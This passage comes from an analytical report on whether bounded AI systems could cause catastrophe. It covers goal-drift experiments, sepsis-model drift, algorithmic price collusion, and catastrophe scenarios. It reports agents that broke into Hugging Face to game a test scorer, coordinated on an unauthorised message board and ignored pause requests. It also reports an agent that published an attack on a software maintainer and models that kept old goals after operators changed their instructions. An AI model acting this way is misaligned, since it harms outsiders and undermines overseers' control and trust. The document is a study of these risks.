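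*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-round experiment with stronger wording and found practically no drift in any of the newer models tested, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most also handled the switch of goals fairly well after 32 rounds, though Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B did not. Results from 2024's models are therefore poor evidence that language-model agents can't keep to a goal. Runs of this length are also short by 2026 standards, and a simulation with two opposed goals and constant nagging is simpler than most jobs.

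### New surroundings

An agent may pursue one goal consistently and still have the wrong one. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and it becomes visible only when the agent's environment changes.

In a classic 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to move around a maze, collect keys and open chests. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each key opened only one chest. The training mazes had many more chests than keys. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, for instance, the agent can open only three chests, and every key is worth collecting. An agent whose goal is to collect keys will do about as well there as one whose goal is to open chests, provided it also opens chests along the way, so the reward does little to distinguish them.

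The researchers then made keys plentiful and chests scarce. With ten keys and three chests, seven of the keys are useless. The agent still moved through the maze skilfully, but it kept collecting keys it couldn't use, because it had learned to value keys for themselves. The agent was not a general optimiser, since it knew only one kind of maze and had no model of its own situation.

A failure like this is mostly bias on Hägele and colleagues' measure, because the agent makes the same mistake every time. More tests in the original mazes wouldn't have revealed the mistake. The researchers needed a different maze, and they could choose one because they already suspected what the agent might have learned.

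Thorstad objects that such examples involve very simple systems, and this has some force. Nobody tells the maze agent in words what its goal is, whereas a language model can read its instructions. But language models can also learn different goals that match the intended one during training. Pleasing the grader and helping the user require the same behaviour whenever the grader is right, and in the experiments on o3, the model increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed.

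Menon and colleagues used fund-management experiments to study goals given in words. In one test, they let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted from its goal, then gave its record to a newer model with the original instructions intact. In another, they had a model pursue profits for 15 rounds, then changed its instructions to minimising emissions without announcing the change.

| Model | Under pressure, with its own record | After taking over a drifted record | After its instructions changed |
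|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Kept the goal | Kept the goal | Followed the new ones |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Kept the goal | Partly recovered | Followed the new ones |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Kept the goal | Partly recovered | Mostly followed the new ones |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kept the goal | Drifted | Followed the new ones |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kept the goal | Some drift | Kept to the old ones |
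| Qwen3-235B | Kept the goal | Drifted | Kept to the old ones |

The results in the other columns would have been hard to predict from the first. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model, which suggests that small differences in the record can determine whether a model recovers. In a harder version of the takeover, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 rounds on the temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right investments within ten rounds. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the investments they had inherited.

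Part of this may be misunderstanding, since GPT-5-mini also failed to follow its goal perfectly when the instruction about using the whole budget was slightly vaguer. Qwen3-235B followed its original instructions more often than Gemini did when a user's message directly contradicted them, yet it drifted more after a takeover, so the models aren't simply giving those instructions too little weight. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room and report that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

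These experiments resemble ordinary practice more than the maze does, because companies already pass long jobs from one model to another, often from a cheap one to a better one, along with the record of the work so far. The last column of the table also gives some reason to worry about correcting agents. An operator who edits an agent's instructions halfway through a job may assume that the agent will obey them, but two of the models carried on as before. They may only have been copying their earlier behaviour rather than protecting a goal, but the operator would have the same problem in either case.

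### Plots, tests and accidents

Inconsistency offers some protection against the classic catastrophe. Suppose a secret plan takes 50 steps and fails if the agent abandons it at any of them. An agent with a 95% chance of keeping to the plan at each step has about an 8% chance of completing it. Copies of the agent that abandon the plan at different moments would also find it hard to work together.

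This protection shrinks quickly as agents become more reliable. If the same agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it completes the plan 78% of the time. Developers are working to make agents finish long jobs, and even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is longer than a working day. A model's errors can become rarer even as variance accounts for a larger share of them. Some plans would also survive a lapse if the agent could read its notes and carry on.

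Sohl-Dickstein finds incoherence less worrying partly because people should notice the danger in advance, whereas a coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until it acted against them. But testing can easily miss rare failures. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of a hundred, 30 test runs have a 74% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300 runs. A company that runs the agent a thousand times a day should expect ten harmful runs a day. Ofria's evolved programs got past his test partly because they varied their behaviour at random. An agent that always failed in the same situation would be easier to catch, if somebody tested that situation.

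Averaging a model's answers can reduce variance. If a model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, as in the third row of the first table, the average of four independent answers has a variance of 1, and incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues found the expected drop when they combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. But they point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again. An operator who opens a valve too far on Monday and not far enough on Tuesday may cause an accident each day, even if the average setting is right.

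Making agents more consistent would prevent some of these accidents, but Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift could also pursue a hidden goal for longer and might be harder to correct. Their reversal test can check for the second problem by measuring whether an agent that has kept to one goal will give it up when its operator changes the instructions.

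## Records of deployed systems: prediction, pricing and software agents

When a deployed system goes wrong, it harms real patients, customers or companies, whereas the agents in the fund experiments lost only simulated money. But field records leave more room for other explanations than laboratory results do, because deployments are not set up as experiments. Several things usually change at once, there is often no comparable group without the system, and people report failures far more often than uneventful days.

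### A sepsis alert in the pandemic

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within hours. Many American hospitals use a program from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical-records software, that estimates each patient's risk from routine data and alerts staff when the risk is high. It can take no other action, and it is about as narrow as the invented help desk's program.

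In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that alerted staff to possible sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that the program was raising spurious alerts because COVID-19 had changed who was in hospital. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had a fever from a virus. This is an example of drift, because the program stayed the same while the patients changed.

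*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* found that the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after.

Part of that rise came from a change in which patients were in hospital, not from the program. The number of patients had fallen by 35%, and those who stayed away were probably healthier than those who came. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. This would not explain the 410 extra alerts a day. Some of those may have been correct, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but the alert count doesn't distinguish correct alerts from false alarms.

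The program also had problems before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019 and found that it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases. So the pandemic made a weak program worse, though it is hard to say by how much. A committee noticed the false alarms and turned the program off, which was as simple a remedy as the sceptic in the help-desk example would expect.

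### Slow decay

Most changes in a hospital are less obvious than a pandemic, but they can still make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. About 11 in every 100 patients had sepsis. The old model missed one more of those 11 than it would have in its own period, and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. A method for adapting the model to newer records did about as well as training it on data up to 2016.

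*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, published in 2025, looked for the changes that cause such decay. When two hospitals replaced a blood test for heart damage with a more sensitive version, the researchers' monitoring system detected no shift in the data. It did detect one at another hospital when the number of two other blood tests performed changed, though the tests themselves did not. Models also transferred well from academic hospitals to community hospitals, but not in the other direction. These results would have been hard to predict, so a hospital that checks its model only after changes that seem important could miss others that worsen the model's performance.

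Both studies used stored records rather than observing a model in daily use. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, from December 2024, notes that the performance of such models in live settings is still understudied. This gap is serious because a model in use affects the records that people later use to judge or retrain it.

### How a model changes its own data

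Suppose 1,000 patients share a certain pattern of readings, and 400 of them will develop sepsis unless doctors treat them early. A model correctly estimates each patient's risk at 40% and raises an alert for each of them. Doctors treat them all, which prevents 300 of the 400 cases. The hospital's records then show 100 cases among the 1,000 patients.

If the hospital retrains the model on those records, the model will learn that the pattern carries a 10% risk. If it raises alerts only above 20%, it will stop raising them for these patients. Doctors who rely on the alerts will treat fewer of these patients early, and cases will rise again. The next retraining will restore the alerts, and the cycle can repeat.

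The alerts' recorded accuracy may also mislead the hospital before it retrains anything. Nine in ten of the alerts now look false because the treatment they prompted worked. A manager who judged alerts by their recorded accuracy would therefore remove one of the most useful.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of loop with real intensive-care records. After one round of retraining, the models' specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly don't flag) fell by 9% to 39%. Hospitals could avoid the problem by recording which treatments an alert had prompted. They could also withhold alerts for some patients at random, but this is hard to justify when an alert might save a life.

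### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A pricing program has more freedom than a sepsis alert, because its decisions take effect without anyone's approval and its rivals respond to them. One simple kind uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. Each entry estimates the total profit from charging that price now and the best prices afterwards, with later profits counting for less. After every round, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

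$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the price charged, *π* is the profit just earned and *s′* is the situation that follows. The discount factor *δ* sets the weight given to later profits, and *α* sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. The program mostly charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random, and does so less often over time.

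Such programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Suppose two ice-cream kiosks each have a high price and a low price, and earn these daily profits:

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 10 each | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| A charges low | A earns 14, B earns 2 | 4 each |

On any single day, each kiosk earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, so ordinary competition leaves them with 4 each. But suppose both tables now lead the kiosks to charge the high price if they charged the same amount yesterday, and the low price otherwise. With *δ* at 0.95, charging the high price every day is worth 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200. A kiosk that undercuts its rival once gets 14 today, 4 tomorrow, when both charge the low price, and then 10 a day again. That is worth 14 + 0.95 × 4 + 0.95² × 200 = 198.3, which is less than it would get by keeping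 its price high. If *δ* were 0.5, keeping the price high would be worth 20 and undercutting 21, so the high prices would not last.

Neither table contains an agreement, or any information about the other kiosk except the price it charged yesterday. But the example assumes that the tables already favour this rule. The harder question is whether untrained programs would learn a similar one.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning programs, each remembering one round, compete in a simulated market with 15 possible prices. In their main example, profits rose 85% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. The figure was 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

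The programs' prices could have been high only because they had failed to learn to undercut each other. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price after learning had finished. The other program then cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their old prices. The same pattern of punishment followed by a return to high prices keeps the kiosks' prices high.

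### Objections to the pricing simulations

In the main example, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to reach stable behaviour. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years to complete that many rounds. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but its real rivals might behave differently from the simulated ones.

The result also depends on how the programs learn. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) gave similar programs enough knowledge of the market to work out what they would have earned at prices they didn't charge. When the programs used this to update their estimates for every price, prices ended up much closer to the competitive level, which was better for customers.

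The objection about learning time mostly does not apply to language models, because they have already learned a great deal about business from text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market, and prices rose well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. The simulated market was much simpler than real ones.

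### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices.

They estimated that adopting the software raised margins by about 9% on average, but not at stations with no nearby competitor. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, and rose by about 28% if both did. The rise began roughly a year after both adopted it, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

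This evidence is stronger than most field records because it includes useful comparisons. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, isolated stations should have benefited too, and they did not. Stations that adopted the software may have differed from the rest in other ways, so Assad and colleagues tried to correct for this by using decisions made at each brand's headquarters. They did not see the software itself, so they could not rule out that neighbouring stations had bought it from the same supplier, which could have designed it to avoid price wars. The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software weakened competition, but much weaker evidence that the programs learned to do so by themselves.

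### Trading programs

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied the same question in financial markets, again using simulation. Their Q-learning traders had private information about an asset's value. A trader that buys heavily on such information pushes the price up and reduces the profit available to everyone who has it, so the traders earn more if they all trade less heavily. They learned to limit their trading in this way without communicating.

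In some simulated markets, the traders held back for the same reason as the kiosks: aggressive trading set off a costly response. In markets with more random noise, they held back because of a flaw in how they learned. A trader that lost money by chance on an aggressive order lowered its estimate of that order and rarely tried it again, so its estimate stayed too low. Because all the traders learned in the same way, they all became too cautious, and all profited. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

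The second mechanism weakens the critics' argument that bounded systems are safe because of their limitations. A trader with better judgement would have kept testing aggressive orders and competed the profits away. The limitation caused the result, as Eurisko's lack of preconceptions did. But this happened in a simulation, and nobody has shown that trading programs behave this way in a real market.

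Owners of pricing and trading programs have less reason to stop them than a hospital has to stop a sepsis alert, because the hospital suffers from its own false alarms. A petrol company profits from high margins, so it does not want to switch its pricing program off, and the customers who pay the higher prices may not know the program exists. The program is not gaming its score either, since its owner wanted profit. Competition law offers limited help because it usually targets agreements between companies, and here there may be none.

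### An agent that attacked a programmer

OpenClaw is free software that lets a language model work continuously as an agent with its own accounts and tools. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character and accusing him of prejudice, and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. It later published an apology.

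Shambaugh investigated the case himself. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives the account of the agent's anonymous operator, who came forward about a week later. The operator had set up the agent to find and fix faults in scientific software and blog about its work. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

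The agent's personality came from a text file that it could edit. If the agent wrote the combative parts itself, this would be a case of a system rewriting its own rules outside the laboratory, but there is little evidence about who wrote which lines.

| Part of the file | Evidence about who wrote it |
|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | The spelling mistake suggests a person |
| "Don't stand down", with advice not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you" | The operator doesn't know when this was added or changed |
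| "Champion Free Speech" | The operator doesn't know this either, though the line misspells "amendment", which suggests a person |
| Other lines in a more polished style | Shambaugh thinks many look machine-written |
| The invitation to edit the file | OpenClaw's standard file also tells the agent to edit it |

Polished wording doesn't prove that this agent wrote a line, because the line could also have come from the standard file or another language model. In the published copy, the "Don't stand down" passage has curly apostrophes, while the rest of the file has straight ones. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's post also has curly apostrophes and the agent's posts don't. This is slight evidence that the operator wrote the passage, or at least pasted it in.

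Nobody can confidently attribute any line of the file to the agent. The agent itself wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." The file included an instruction to inform the user of any change, but the operator doesn't mention receiving such a notice.

Whether the agent acted alone is also unproven. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The evidence for the first explanation is that the agent was active for 59 hours without a break and published long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. But the operator is anonymous and may have invented the file, and the only logs are of the agent's actions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought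 the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but pointed out that an owner could easily have told it to.

The case is weak evidence that agents rewrite themselves into something worse. If Shambaugh's 75% estimate is about right, it is better evidence that an ordinary agent with a rude but fairly mild personality file can do real harm to a stranger. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and one of its few firm rules was, in effect, to be decent. Nobody has counted how many agents with similar files had their code rejected that month and did not retaliate.

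### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

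OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, with a longer technical report. On the same day, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

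Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, says this was the most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning. OpenAI instead calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver. The accounts overlap, since some agents did hope to find solutions, and both describe gaming the test.

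The agents' motive suggests that they were acting on calculation rather than habit. Within hours, they had worked out a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they spent days looking for a way round this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by simply submitting the answers. An agent that merely repeated a rewarded trick would probably have done so, but these agents acted on a mistaken belief about the scorer.

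### Causes and counts

The agents had an unusually strong reason to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This is consistent with training, where shortcuts spread fastest on tasks that honest attempts fail to solve. It also fits the finding that GPT-5 cheated much less on impossible tasks when it could hand them to a human.

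Training had also encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often during one training run that contributed to the internal model, and were sometimes rewarded for it. In rare cases, they had learned to leave each other messages without permission, probably because other training had rewarded them for working together. OpenAI calls the break-in an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

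That may be right, but there were earlier signs of trouble. Agents had been leaving one another messages in OpenAI's systems since May, and an internal team noticed some of the messages late that month. In late June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided that they didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI detected the agents' later activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The help-desk manager's repair depended on complaints reaching her in time. At OpenAI the warnings arrived early, but the leaders responsible for responding didn't understand what they meant.

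OpenAI also reports the closest thing to a controlled comparison. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. The rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is good evidence that the setting mattered a great deal, though OpenAI has the most to gain from that conclusion.

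Unlike most incidents, this one allows a rough count of the agents that weren't involved. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% used the message board. Of 533 agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack, at least briefly. This doesn't prove that the board made them misbehave, because agents mostly found it when they were already stuck and looking for ways to cheat.

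A list of incidents can't give a rate without a count of the jobs agents did in the same period, and such counts are rare.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact private information, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted anything else it removed that was important to their conclusions. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the events under investigation. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They didn't see it lie, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

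### Whether these agents are still bounded

The Hugging Face agents came much closer to a general optimiser in breadth and depth of search than any other system in these records. They moved between programming, reading research papers, breaking into computers and organising one another's work, and they pursued some projects for days. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even over a long run, so the limits of a single agent are a poor guide to what several hundred can do.

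The agents' understanding of their own situation was detailed but unreliable. They knew they were being scored, how much of their budget was left, and that they would stop running once they submitted an answer. But they were wrong about the scorer, and many seemed to assume it wouldn't read their reasoning.

The agents were least like general optimisers in how consistently they pursued one goal. Each began with its own task, and some dropped it to work for what they called the "collective" or "swarm". Several gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. Agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. A few refused to take part on ethical grounds, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

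These systems still count as bounded by the definition used so far, but mainly because their purposes were inconsistent. The argument that such systems are safe because they are narrow or can't plan therefore doesn't apply to them.

OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their tasks and began collecting credentials, access and information because these might be useful to the group. This looks like the instrumental convergence in the classic argument, though the agents' ultimate aim was only to pass a test. But Omohundro's chess robot would have resisted being switched off, whereas some of these agents volunteered to end their own runs, which contradicts the argument.

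The agents' inconsistency did not make them reliably cautious either. One agent objected that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission and carried on.

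## Arguments about whether bounded systems could cause a catastrophe

The Hugging Face agents broke into one company and took some of its data and code. A catastrophe here means the death of a large part of humanity, or the permanent loss of human control over the future. To be catastrophic, a failure would have to affect many more people, continue despite attempts to stop it, and do irreparable damage. None of this has to result from the failing system's own intelligence.

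*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a "flash war". Two countries each build a system to detect attacks by the other, and set it to retaliate automatically with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. The detector could be as simple as a hospital's sepsis alert, because the danger comes from people connecting it to weapons. In another version, human officers decide whether to retaliate, but they are under orders to do so whenever the detector reports an attack, so the result is the same.

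A bounded system could therefore cause a catastrophe if people gave it enough authority. It is unclear whether anyone would be that reckless, but most of the arguments start from decisions that look more reasonable.

### A dangerous answer that somebody uses

According to *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a system with no aims can be dangerous simply because its answers are very good. The argument has four premises:

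- The system finds more effective ways to reach a goal than its users would.
- Some of these are dangerous, and the users can't reliably tell which.
- Somebody carries one of them out.
- Nobody can undo the result.

The essay supports the first two with variations on its paperclip story. When the user forbids the model to call itself, the model suggests getting another model to do the same job. When the user allows the model only to advise a paperclip factory, it helps invent self-replicating machines that a single wrong message could turn against everyone. The essay compares this with the discovery of DNA, which was not part of a plan to end the human race but made engineered viruses feasible.

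In the story's main version, the user reads the model's script and decides not to run it. But one careful user is little protection when a system has millions of users. Suppose one answer in ten million is dangerous, and one reader in a hundred acts on such an answer. At a billion answers a day, someone would carry out a dangerous plan about once a day.

Most of those plans would do only local harm, since killing millions of people usually takes materials, skill and time that an answer can't supply. The essay avoids this objection by imagining a model that can help invent self-replicating machines, but such a model is hardly bounded, apart from having no aims. The argument does show that a system without aims can still be unsafe. How much harm it could do depends on how good its answers are and what its users can do with them.

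### Disaster by accident

In an online discussion, one participant argued that optimisation is unusually dangerous only when a system uses a model of the world to search for ways to reach its goal. They asked for an example of a global disaster caused by any other kind of optimiser.

Someone replied with a story about a program that tries to fill computer memory with zeros and starts out able only to read and write memory. By accident, it finds a security hole that lets it write to memory it shouldn't reach. Then it happens to find the network connection and learns which requests bring back zeros, and its flood of requests cripples other computers. After several more accidents, it blocks all radio communication and finally produces enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The story's inventor admitted that this would take a lot of luck, but pointed out that evolution had also produced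 complex results by a simple process.

How much luck the disaster requires depends on whether each accident is rewarded. Suppose it takes five changes, each of which turns up once in 10,000 tries. If every change produces more zeros, the program can keep each one as it turns up and needs about 50,000 tries in all, but if only the full set does, it needs about 10<sup>20</sup>. The early steps in the story resemble things that evolved programs have done, such as deleting the files that held the correct answers. The last steps are much less plausible, because radiation has no obvious tendency to put zeros in memory, and people would respond to a crippled network long before then.

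The flash war answers the participant's request better, because people have already built a way for the detector to cause a disaster, so it doesn't have to find one.

### Many systems, each pursuing its own measure

A catastrophe could also build up from many systems that each do limited harm. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) notes that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, but badly for the goals behind them, such as less crime. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so institutions increasingly achieve what they can measure. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them, and companies increase profits, eventually by manipulating customers and regulators.

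For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. Christiano's argument depends on the premise that this stops working once society is too complex for people to follow. They then have to leave the corrections to AI systems, which pursue measurable goals of their own. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a time. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

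This premise is plausible where harm is hard to trace, but Christiano gives little reason to think it would hold everywhere at once. A commenter on his post also objected that readers overlook the ending of such stories, in which AI systems control military force that humanity can't overcome. That is a substantial extra premise, because people who still commanded the armed forces could regain a great deal of control.

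Critch puts more weight on competition. In his main story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. He also tells a version in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and another in which banks automate to keep up, and both end the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which will still get there if one member wanders off. Similarly, repairing or closing one company would achieve little, because a competitor would take its place.

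One objection to Critch's story is that a company that faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and compete just as well, so it's unclear why it would use up the oxygen they breathe. The companies in the story have opaque real objectives that came from training and that nobody chose. Competition explains why people automate, but without these faulty objectives it doesn't explain why automation kills them.

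*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system did what it was told. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on people's work. Workers have received about 60% of America's GDP for over a century. Most governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did all this work, institutions would have much less reason to look after people. The paper compares this with states that are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes and so depend less on their citizens.

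Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income might not protect people, because they would rely on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little influence over what happens. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs.

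This argument applies only to AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything, even if they have no stable goals and don't seek power. It therefore has little bearing on narrow programs like a sepsis alert.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to recognise what is happening and organise against it, which could slow, divert or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies enriched by AI to spend money on influencing governments and public opinion. Neither side can say how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially reassuring, because he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it.

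### Shared faults

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how a gradual loss of control could also end suddenly, with many smaller disruptions weakening society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Such an event is much more likely if many systems have the same fault.

Suppose an essential service runs on 1,000 AI systems, and each has a 1% chance of failing each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all the systems fail in the same year is 0.01<sup>1000</sup>, or 10<sup>−2000</sup>. If the systems are copies that share a fault, and the conditions that trigger it have a 1% chance of arising each year, the chance that they all fail in the same year is 1%.

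| | 1,000 independent systems | 1,000 copies with a common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least 100 fail in the same year | About 10<sup>−64</sup> | 1% |
| Chance that all fail in the same year | 10<sup>−2000</sup> | 1% |
| Chance of no failures in twenty years | About 10<sup>−87</sup> | 82% |

Independent systems and copies have the same average number of failures, so the average does not measure the danger. Independent systems fail about ten times a year, so their owners regularly practise repairing them. The copies will probably run for twenty years without a failure, and people will come to trust them.

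If only a tenth of each system's 1% risk of failure comes from a fault they all share, the chance that they all fail together is still about 0.1%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only to the extent that their systems don't share the fault.

Real copies fall somewhere between the two columns. Copies of the same model share errors that always go in the same direction, but errors that vary at random from one attempt to the next are mostly independent. A shared fault also needs a shared trigger, as COVID-19 was for sepsis alerts. The failure of 1,000 help desks on the same morning would not be a catastrophe, so the calculation matters only for systems that people can't do without or can't stop in time.

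Christiano thinks an unrecoverable failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some automated systems would fail under the strain, creating stranger conditions that would cause others to fail, and frightened people would make mistakes too. Ordinary drift could produce this sequence, but in Christiano's account society couldn't recover because the collapse would leave behind powerful, influence-seeking AI systems that people probably couldn't remove. Without such systems, survivors could rebuild, provided they still knew how to run essential services without the machines.

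### Bounded systems that produce less bounded ones

The classic argument would still apply if a bounded system built a general optimiser or became one. The script in the paperclip story would build an agent, and a satisficer might build a maximiser. In one version of Critch's story, an automated engineer upgrades the software that manages companies.

Training could have the same effect. Christiano points out that a system that sought influence would perform well in training, because that is how it would gain influence. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, so it may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

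Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power theorems, now rejects much of this reasoning. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he argues that there is no good evidence that a language model will start scheming merely because developers make it larger and give it light training on human feedback. He still has four worries:

- People will turn models into agents by adding other software, then give them large projects.
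- Competition will push companies to automate economic decisions.
- Governments will misuse AI.
- Power and wealth will concentrate in opaque automated systems and the people who own them.

None of these requires a model to develop a secret goal. His second and fourth worries are close to those of Critch and of Kulveit and colleagues.

When a commenter asked about training capable models for a very long time to pursue outcomes in many environments, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea because it might well produce broad agency, though he didn't think it would obviously lead to disaster. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on long tasks, so his reassurance about light training applies to less of current practice than it did in 2024. He also wrote that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally sought to maximise its reward. The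 later experiments in which o3 favoured whatever it believed the grader wanted cast some doubt on that claim.

Nobody has shown a bounded system producing a general optimiser. The agent that spent eight days rewriting a research agent produced only a better research agent. Even if a bounded system did produce something much more capable, the new system would still need a harmful goal and enough power to defeat people. This possibility is a reason not to assume that today's limits will last, but it doesn't make any step of the classic argument more likely.

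### The case for ordinary correction

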